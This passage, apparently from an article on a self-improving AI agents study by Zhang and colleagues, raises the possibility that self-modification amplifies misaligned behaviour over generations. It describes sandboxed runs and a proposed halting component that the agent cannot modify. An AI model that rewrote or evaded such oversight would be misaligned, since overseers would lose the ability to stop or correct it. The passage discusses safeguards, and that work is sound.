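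Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that self-improvement could amplify misaligned behavior over generations if the benchmarks leave out safety. They ran their agents in isolated environments with time limits and found no sign of harmful behavior. For future systems, they suggest exploring a component that can evaluate and halt the rest of the agent but that the agent can't modify. This resembles Weaver's proposal to protect some of a program's code from rewriting.
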